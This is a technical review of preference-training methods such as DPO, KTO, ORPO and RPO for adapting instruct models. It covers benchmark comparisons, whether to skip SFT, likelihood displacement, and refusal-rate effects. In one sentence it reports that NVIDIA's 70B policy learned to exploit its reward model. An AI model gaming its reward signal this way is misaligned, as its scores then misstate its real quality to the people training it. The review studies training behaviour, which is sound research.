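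ORPO and DPOP ranked highest among the losses. ORPO includes an SFT term on the preferred answer, and DPOP, as originally defined, penalises any fall in that answer's probability. This fits Pang and colleagues' success on maths problems with DPO plus a likelihood term. The evidence is only suggestive, since neither result passes the corrected threshold.

Li's figure of 50 points for model size mostly measures the starting checkpoints. Before Li's training, the 7B model was already 56 points ahead of the 0.5B model because of the Qwen team's work. So for someone adapting a model, a better starting checkpoint helps far more than a better loss, as Meng and colleagues' results also suggested. Li also recommends investing in better data. That may well be right, but the experiments kept the source of the training problems fixed, so they cannot show how much the source matters.

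Training on new answers helped more than most changes to the loss. GRPO, which samples new answers during training, reached 58.0% at 1.5B, about 9 points above DPO, but used 2.8 GPU-hours compared with 0.33 for DPO. At 0.5B, GRPO was slightly worse than DPO and used far more compute, perhaps because such a small model rarely produces a correct solution to learn from.

In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, ORPO lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's from 7.35 to 5.41. Both drops are far larger than the noise in the grades. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training may have damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO and KTO, though still low for LoRA. But ORPO came top in Li's test on a Qwen instruct model, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score in the tests by Meng and colleagues, and left SmolLM3-3B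 almost unchanged. The loss is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and an error in the set-up, such as a wrong chat format, is at least as plausible. Whatever the cause, anyone who trains an instruct model should read some of its answers before trusting the training log.

### DPO against KTO by family and size

The table shows DPO's lead over KTO in each comparison. Negative values mean KTO was ahead. In all but the last two rows, the starting model is a public instruct checkpoint with no further SFT.

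| Starting model | Measure | DPO's lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | GSM8K, % | +0.2 | Li |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K, % | −2.1 | Li |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GSM8K, % | −0.9 | Li |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K, % | +3.6 | Li |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MT-Bench, out of 10 | +0.14 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MT-Bench, out of 10 | +0.11 | Sinha and colleagues |
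| SmolLM3-3B | MT-Bench, out of 10 | 0.00 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | GSM8K, % | −4.7 | Saeidi and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, % | +2.3 | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, % | +7.2 | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama-3 8B after NVIDIA's SFT | Win rate over the SFT model, % | +8.8 | Sun and colleagues |
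| Llama-3 70B after NVIDIA's SFT | Win rate over the SFT model, % | +14.0 | Sun and colleagues |

Below 5 billion parameters, no difference between the methods is convincing. KTO's 2.1-point lead on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct shrank to 0.7 when Li ran each method five times. DPO's largest leads are on Llama 3 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, in tests where another model judges chat answers. On maths, the better method depends on the model family, with KTO ahead on Mistral and DPO on the 7B Qwen model.

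The learning rate could explain part of DPO's advantage. Li used a fifth of the rate that KTO's inventors recommend as a starting point, while Sinha et al. and Sun et al. used about a tenth. The data also favoured DPO because they started out as preference pairs. None of these studies shows how KTO would perform on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The Korean company Motif Technologies also chose DPO over KTO for its own model. Its *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes trying both methods on a mixture of public preference datasets, after SFT on roughly 5 million examples. The company reports that DPO consistently performed better and gave more appropriate answers. It gives no scores or settings for this comparison, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or whether KTO had a suitable learning rate. The comparison also doesn't test skipping SFT, because it started from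 the company's own SFT model.

Sinha and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using only the model's internal activations. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, KTO raised the best probe's accuracy from 84.4% before training to 95.8%, while DPO lowered it to 80.3%. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, KTO raised it from 89.0% to 97.0%, and DPO lowered it to 84.7%. On SmolLM3-3B, KTO raised it from 76.6% to 92.2%, and DPO left it unchanged.

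These differences inside the models aren't a reason to choose KTO, because its answers got no better grades than DPO's on any of the three models. Probe accuracy is also weak evidence of quality. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it was 78.6% after ORPO, close to DPO's 80.3%, although ORPO had broken the model. Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's effect partly to a heavier weight on undesirable answers, but they list a weight of 1 for both desirable and undesirable answers. The KTO probes may also have used different data, since the researchers drew the pairs from the version of UltraFeedback that matched each method.

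### The order of training in developers' recipes

Developers who build a model from scratch still run SFT before preference training. Mistral did this for Ministral 3, and the LLM-jp-4 team and Motif Technologies did the same. All three started from base models, so their recipes don't show whether someone adapting a finished instruct model needs to repeat SFT.

Part of Motif's recipe is close to the no-SFT route. The company ran DPO first on a broad public collection of preference pairs, then on a new mixture that it considers more curated and that included human votes between chatbots. The second run started from the best checkpoint of the first, with no SFT in between. Someone who applies DPO to a released model that has already had preference training does much the same, but usually without the developer's data. Motif's developers believed that the two stages would keep DPO from overfitting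 to its pairs, but they do not report comparing them with a single stage.

### RPO and NVIDIA's models

Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Li reports results for relative RPO, reward-aware RPO or the version of DPO with a likelihood term that some software calls RPO. Both studies include ORPO, which is a different method despite its similar name. Someone who wants to use RPO on Qwen3 or SmolLM3 therefore has to extrapolate from other families. The results for relative RPO come from Llama 2 and Mistral-7B after new SFT. DPO with a likelihood term has a result from an instruct model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, but that model dates from 2023.

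The evidence for reward-aware RPO comes mainly from NVIDIA, which first used it to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct on fixed pairs of answers. In later tests on Llama 3, the KL version of RPO roughly tied with DPO, but those tests started from base models that NVIDIA had put through its own SFT. When NVIDIA adapted an instruct model in 2024, it chose reinforcement learning instead of RPO.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe that project in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They first turned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into a reward model, having found in early tests that the instruct version was a better starting point than the base version. They then used the reward model to train an instruct model with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more probable. The result, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts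 with a language model as the judge, which was the highest score at the start of October 2024. This is good evidence that a released instruct model can still have plenty of room for improvement, but not that DPO, KTO or RPO would have achieved the same.

The reward model needed surprisingly little training data, only 6,766 pairs. Three to five people judged most pairs, recording which answer they preferred and by how much. Wang and colleagues discarded 10% of the tasks because the judges disagreed too much, and left out another 22% of samples that had no clear winner overall. This filtering raised agreement between judges from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A company with a small annotation budget may do better to spend it on several judgements per pair than on more pairs.

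Their data also provide a test of the idea behind reward-aware RPO, that it helps to know how much better one answer is than the other. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with and without this information and measured how often each one scored the better of two answers higher. The model trained without it did so 91.5% of the time. Giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in quality raised this to 92.7%, but requiring the reward model's scores to differ by at least the recorded gap left it at 91.5%. The information seems to help a little, depending on how the loss uses it.

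Sun and colleagues later compared reward-aware RPO with RLOO, the kind of reinforcement learning used to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that judges each answer against the average of the other answers to the same prompt. It is mathematically the same as reward-aware RPO with the squared distance when the model generates fresh answers during training. With fresh answers, RLOO's win rate was 74.8% on the 8B model and 76.1% on the 70B model, about 3 and 9 points below the KL version of reward-aware RPO. The KL version also moved away from the reference model more slowly, and its training stayed stable, whereas an RLOO run broke down partway through. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend the KL version to anyone who has a strong reward model. The 70B figures come from one run per method, and both models had just been through NVIDIA's SFT, so the advantage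 may not carry over to a released instruct model.

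## When does skipping SFT fail or damage the model?

Preference training on an instruct model goes wrong in two main ways. First, the preference data may consist of answers that the model would almost never write, so training gives it little guidance about the answers it does write. Second, the preferred and rejected answers may be so alike that lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred one. Training on the model's own answers reduces the first problem but can make the second worse. A new SFT stage helps with the first but doesn't reliably prevent the second.

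### Answers missing from the data

DPO measures how far the policy has moved only on the answers in its pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* shows what this allows in a case with three possible answers, here A, B and C. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The data contain one pair, in which A beats B. With *a* and *b* for the policy's probabilities of A and B, the reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss becomes

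$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

C does not appear in it. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever *b* is zero, whether the policy always writes A or writes A 10% of the time and C the other 90%. The same is true partway through training, as these figures for a beta of 0.1 show.

| Policy | A | B | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.693 |
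| Probability goes to A | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 0.489 |
| Probability goes to C | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.489 |

The optimal RLHF policy could not produce the last row, because it multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor, and C's reference probability is zero, so C would stay at zero.

The loss allows this outcome but doesn't cause it. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's alone, and A would gain the probability that B lost. But a real network computes every score from the same weights, so changing A's and B's scores can also raise C's. The researchers checked this using a small network with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. DPO raised the probability of one answer that the pairs didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such answers unlikely because it generates its own answers during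 training, and the KL penalty applies to those too.

They then trained a chat model on someone else's preference data, as many people who skip SFT do. The model was Llama-2-7B after SFT on the public Alpaca dataset, and the data was SafeRLHF, a set of pairs labeled for safety and helpfulness. Each DPO row in the table seems to build on the one above it, except the last, which replaces the dataset's pairs with new ones. The helpfulness scores are relative to a published safety-trained model.

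| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the Alpaca model) | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on the dataset's safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| SFT on safe answers, then four rounds of DPO on the model's own answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
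| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The extra SFT stage added 16.4 points to the safety rate after DPO, and the paper says this stage closed the gap between the model and the data. Some of the gain must have come from copying safe answers. Another table lists a Llama 2 SFT model with a safety rate of 52.1%. If that is the model after SFT on safe answers, about 10 of the 16 points were present before DPO began.

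DPO did much worse on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. An SFT version of Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems. After DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, it solved none and wrote meaningless snippets. DPO on programs the model had written reached 3.2%, while PPO, which also learned from the results of running the code, reached 22.4%. Training DPO on the model's own samples evidently isn't enough when the task is this hard for the model.

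### When the model's own answers help

On-policy answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy answers come from other models or people. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the value of on-policy answers depends on how often the reference model already writes good ones. They tested this with artificial rewards based only on answer length, so that they always knew the best answer.

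When shorter was always better, the reference model rarely wrote the best answers, and sampling fresh answers more often led to shorter answers in fewer training steps. Fresh sampling also helped when the preference data had mostly very short answers and so overlapped little with the model's own. It made little difference when the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which was close to what the model already wrote. Fresh samples gave the same benefit with Pythia-1.4B and a reward model of human preferences.

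In the length tests, a reward model trained on the old comparisons scored the fresh answers, so the gain did not require new human judgements. This won't always work, since NVIDIA's 70B policy learned to exploit such a reward model.

None of these models was a released instruct model. Huang and Goyal tested two released instruct models, and only one gained more from its own answers than from Gemma's.

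### Four sources of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly, with no SFT stage first. They took 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and made four sets of pairs:

- UltraFeedback's existing answers and judgements. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the preferred answers.
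- Two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4 Turbo choosing the better one.
- One answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it that GPT-4 Turbo had improved with as few changes as possible. The researchers call these contrastive revisions, or CLAIR.
- One answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a new one from GPT-4 Turbo, with the latter always preferred.

They trained on each set with DPO, a version of KTO for pairs, SFT on the preferred answers, and two new losses. With *r*_w and *r*_l for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, these are

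$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one more, which makes sense when even the preferred answer is worse than what the model would write. The table shows changes in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints per run. The first figure in each cell is for the June 2024 questions and the second is for the August ones. Before preference training, the model scored 41.5% and 40.5%.

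| Pairs | DPO | KTO for pairs | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's answers | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.9 / +1.2 | −1.6 / +0.4 | −2.0 / +1.3 | +0.6 / +3.5 |
| The model's own answers | +0.6 / +2.7 | −0.5 / +1.1 | −0.9 / +2.6 | 0.0 / +2.2 | +1.6 / +3.1 |
| Revisions | −1.7 / +2.8 | +0.8 / +2.9 | −0.9 / +0.9 | +2.9 / +4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo always preferred | −6.9 / −4.4 | −5.2 / +0.5 | +0.5 / +2.7 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / +0.2 |

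The same training often looks 2 to 4 points better on the August questions than on the June ones, so small differences between cells mean little. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points comes from the best of the 18 checkpoints trained with APO-zero on revisions, chosen by its score on the June test.

The bottom row is the clearest case of damage from skipping SFT. DPO trained on better answers than in the top two rows, yet it made the model worse on both sets of questions. SFT on the same answers did no harm. The revisions also came from GPT-4 Turbo, so the quality of the preferred answers can't be the cause. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think the fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers differed from Llama's in many irrelevant ways, and that DPO learned those differences too. Huang and Goyal's rule of always preferring Gemma's answer failed in a similar way.

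KTO did worse than DPO when the preferred answers came mostly from weaker models, and better when they came from GPT-4 Turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues predicted this, because KTO raises the probability of answers marked desirable whether or not the model could already do better. With UltraFeedback's answers, KTO lowered the model's score on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 5.7 points, while DPO raised it by 2.9. The learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, far below what KTO's inventors recommend, doesn't explain why the ranking depends on the data.

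SFT seems to have done serious harm in one case, but that case is weak evidence that SFT itself damages instruct models. After SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred answers, the model lost 22 points on AlpacaEval and its answers grew by more than 12,000 characters on average, so it had probably stopped ending them properly. The researchers cut training answers off at 512 tokens, which removes the stop marker from long ones and may have caused the problem. Their SFT figures also appear to contain errors. The June results for the model's own answers and for revisions are identical, and one run's best checkpoint scores below its average.

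### How preferred answers become less likely

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues noticed that DPO behaved like APO-zero early in training and more like APO-down later. Likelihood displacement is a fall in the preferred answer's probability, and the equal-loss example showed that DPO's loss allows it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains why it happens and where the lost probability goes.

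They reduced the problem to one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They gave three models one pass of SFT on the preferred words, then trained them with DPO. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose. The change was harmless in other cases, such as when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" and the probability of "Yes" fell almost to zero, but variants such as "yes" replaced it.

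A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. It scores each possible next token by how well that token's own list of numbers matches the hidden state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". Every other token's score changes according to how well its list matches this difference.

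Suppose each list has two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. Let "No" be (−2, 0), "Never" (−3, 1) and "Yes" (2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1), which means more agreement and less emphasis. One step in that direction from a hidden state of (−1, −2) has these effects.

| Token | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
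| No | 2 | 0 | 72% | 49% |
| Never | 1 | −3 | 27% | 2% |
| Yes | −2 | 0 | 1% | 49% |

DPO has increased the lead of "No" over "Never" from 1 to 3, as it is designed to. But "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With *H*_w and *H*_l for the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected answers, it is

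$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the dot product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of *H*_w. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The derivation assumes that training can change each hidden state freely, which isn't true of a real network, so the researchers tested the prediction. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The preferred answers' probabilities fell more at higher scores and rose at the lowest scores. The number of characters that differed between the answers did not predict this. Revisions that keep most of the wording are therefore not necessarily risky, and comparing the text of two answers isn't enough to identify the risky pairs.

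Tajwar and colleagues found a similar contrast. On Pythia-1.4B, DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers. On a Mistral-7B SFT model trained with UltraFeedback, where a GPT-4 answer might be paired with a GPT-3.5 one, DPO raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one. They think both the larger model and the more distinct answers helped.

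### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two instruct models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They followed the usual recipe for on-policy DPO without a new SFT stage. Each model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between answers with the same label.

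After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. This differs from the loss of some helpfulness that safety training often causes, because refusal was the only behavior the researchers were training the models to show.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and the tie-breaker made one of them the rejected answer. As in the "No" against "Never" example, lowering the probability of one refusal made refusing in general less likely. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals did the same damage.

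Using answers from other models avoided the problem. When Razin and colleagues trained on the benchmark's human-labelled answers, which came from a varied set of models, the preferred answers became more likely and the refusal rate did not fall. In the Singlish study, where the preferred answer was a GPT-4o refusal and the rejected one was the model's own toxic reply, both DPO and KTO greatly increased refusals. Training on pairs of a model's own answers is therefore riskiest for an instruct model that already behaves well most of the time. In general chat, the probability that preferred answers lose probably goes to other acceptable answers, since DPO has improved many models there.

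### Does KTO or a likelihood term prevent this?

Razin and colleagues did not test KTO but list it among the methods to investigate. Its loss offers some protection because it keeps pushing a desirable answer up after the gap to the undesirable one has grown. This protection comes late, however, because in the first step KTO pushes the two answers in opposite directions with equal strength, as DPO does. The pushes become very unequal only after large falls in log-ratio.

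KTO's labels, which rate each answer separately, may help more than its loss. In the refusal experiment, someone using KTO could have labelled both refusals desirable, whereas DPO has to reject one of them. Splitting existing preference pairs into single answers loses this advantage, because the rejected answer is still labelled undesirable.

There is direct evidence that adding a likelihood term helps. When Razin and colleagues added an SFT loss on the preferred answer, refusal rates no longer fell. Training with plain DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Pang and colleagues had earlier found that the likelihood term also stopped correct maths solutions from becoming less likely.

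### Safety and diversity after preference training

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on safety, factual accuracy, brevity and diversity. All the models started from a version of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 base model, that had already undergone SFT on the AlpacaFarm instruction data, so the study can show how the methods differ after SFT but not whether skipping it is safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts that each model answered harmfully. The preference data included training examples from the first set only.

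| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| SFT, then PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |

In the first row, only the later stage used any safety data, so the result doesn't prove that SFT teaches safety badly. DPO's success here doesn't contradict its failure in the refusal experiment. Janiak and colleagues kept only safety pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, which may be why the DPO model wrongly refused at most 2.2% of harmless prompts. KTO may have done worse on new prompts partly because its beta was 0.5, while DPO's was 0.1.

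The effect on diversity was modest. Janiak and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored their variety in three ways. The combined score hardly differed between methods, but every method except ORPO produced answers that varied less in meaning than the SFT model's. DPO and KTO also tended to make answers wordier. Every method scored 10 to 19 points lower for factual accuracy on AlpacaEval's instructions than on instructions resembling its training data, and DPO's score dropped least. The judge was Llama-3.1-70B, and people agreed with its safety verdicts 98% of the time.

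### Remedies and what they cost

Sampling answers from the model itself is the best-supported remedy for mismatched data. It takes computing time and needs a judge for the new answers. It fails when the model almost never writes a good answer, as in the programming tests, and when almost all its answers are equally good, as in the refusal experiment.

Filtering helps in the second case. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues list as a key limitation that it cannot account for how distinguishable the two answers are. Razin and colleagues filtered pairs by CHES score, which takes one pass of the model over the data to compute, but they had to discard at least 85% of their pairs because refusal rates fell again when they kept more. A simpler filter drops pairs whose answers have the same safety label. In the SafeRLHF tests, this raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 95.8%, but removing the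 pairs with two safe answers, the only ones in which the more helpful answer won on helpfulness alone, cut the helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86.

A likelihood term is easy to add and keeps all the data. It trains the model to copy the preferred answers, so the harm it does depends on how good they are. With UltraFeedback, it would move Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards answers written mostly by weaker models. It is a better choice when the people adapting the model have checked the answers or had experts write them.

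A short SFT stage on the preferred answers brings the model closer to the data before DPO begins. In the SafeRLHF tests, it raised both safety and helpfulness. It does not reliably prevent likelihood displacement, which occurred in Razin and colleagues' experiments with one-word answers even though they began with such a stage. SFT can also make the rejected answers more likely, and the resulting model replaces the developer's model as the reference for DPO.

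Raising beta makes the loss flatten out at a smaller gap in log-ratio, so the probabilities of both answers have less room to fall. But beta doesn't change the direction of the first step, and in the three-answer example the loss has the same minimum at every beta. A high beta also limits the desired changes to the model, and it lowered KTO's GSM8K score in the KTO paper's tests.

Whichever remedy they choose, people adapting a model should track the average log-probability of the preferred answers. If it falls, they can sample from the model to see which answers have become more likely instead.

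### What SFT can teach and what it can erase

SFT can teach a model to do something it almost never does, because SFT's effect is strongest on unlikely tokens. If the model gives the next token in an example a probability of *p*, SFT raises that token's score with a strength of 1 − *p*. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the strength is 0.999, and it stays high until the token is likely.

As the clinic example showed, preference training on the model's own answers can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples. Adding a good answer from another source to the pairs doesn't fully solve this, because DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected answer, and most of that probability moves to answers the model already tends to write. Suppose a company wants replies in Malay from a model that always answers in English. Making one English reply less likely mainly makes other English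 replies more likely. SFT on a few thousand Malay replies raises the probability of Malay directly.

In programming tests, SFT helped Code Llama 7B more than the 34B model. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 7B model solved 10.8% of introductory problems in five attempts. SFT on correct programs raised this to 30.0%, but DPO on the model's own programs then lowered it to 20.9%. The 34B model already solved 32.8% and gained only 5.8 points from SFT.

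A trait's rarity alone doesn't make SFT necessary. In Tajwar and colleagues' length tests, DPO was much better than SFT at producing unusually short answers. The model's own samples varied in length, so the preference pairs contrasted shorter answers with longer ones. DPO could use that contrast to produce answers shorter than any of the examples, while SFT could only imitate the examples. Preference training can therefore strengthen a trait that already appears in some of the model's answers, such as brevity, but it can't be relied on to teach one that appears in none.

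The same push explains why SFT erases earlier training. As it raises the logit of the example's token, it lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. This most strongly lowers the tokens the model would otherwise have been likely to produce, which in an instruct model reflect the developer's training. The SFT loss has no reference model to limit the change. It also covers only the prompts in the data, so training on Malay customer replies does nothing to preserve the model's arithmetic or refusals, which depend on the same weights.

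Someone who needs SFT can reduce this loss by mixing the instruct model's own answers to general prompts into the training data. The model already gives the tokens in these answers high probabilities, so they cause only small weight updates until the new examples start to change those answers. Ding and Wang protected the general scores of Llama-3-70B-Instruct in a similar way.
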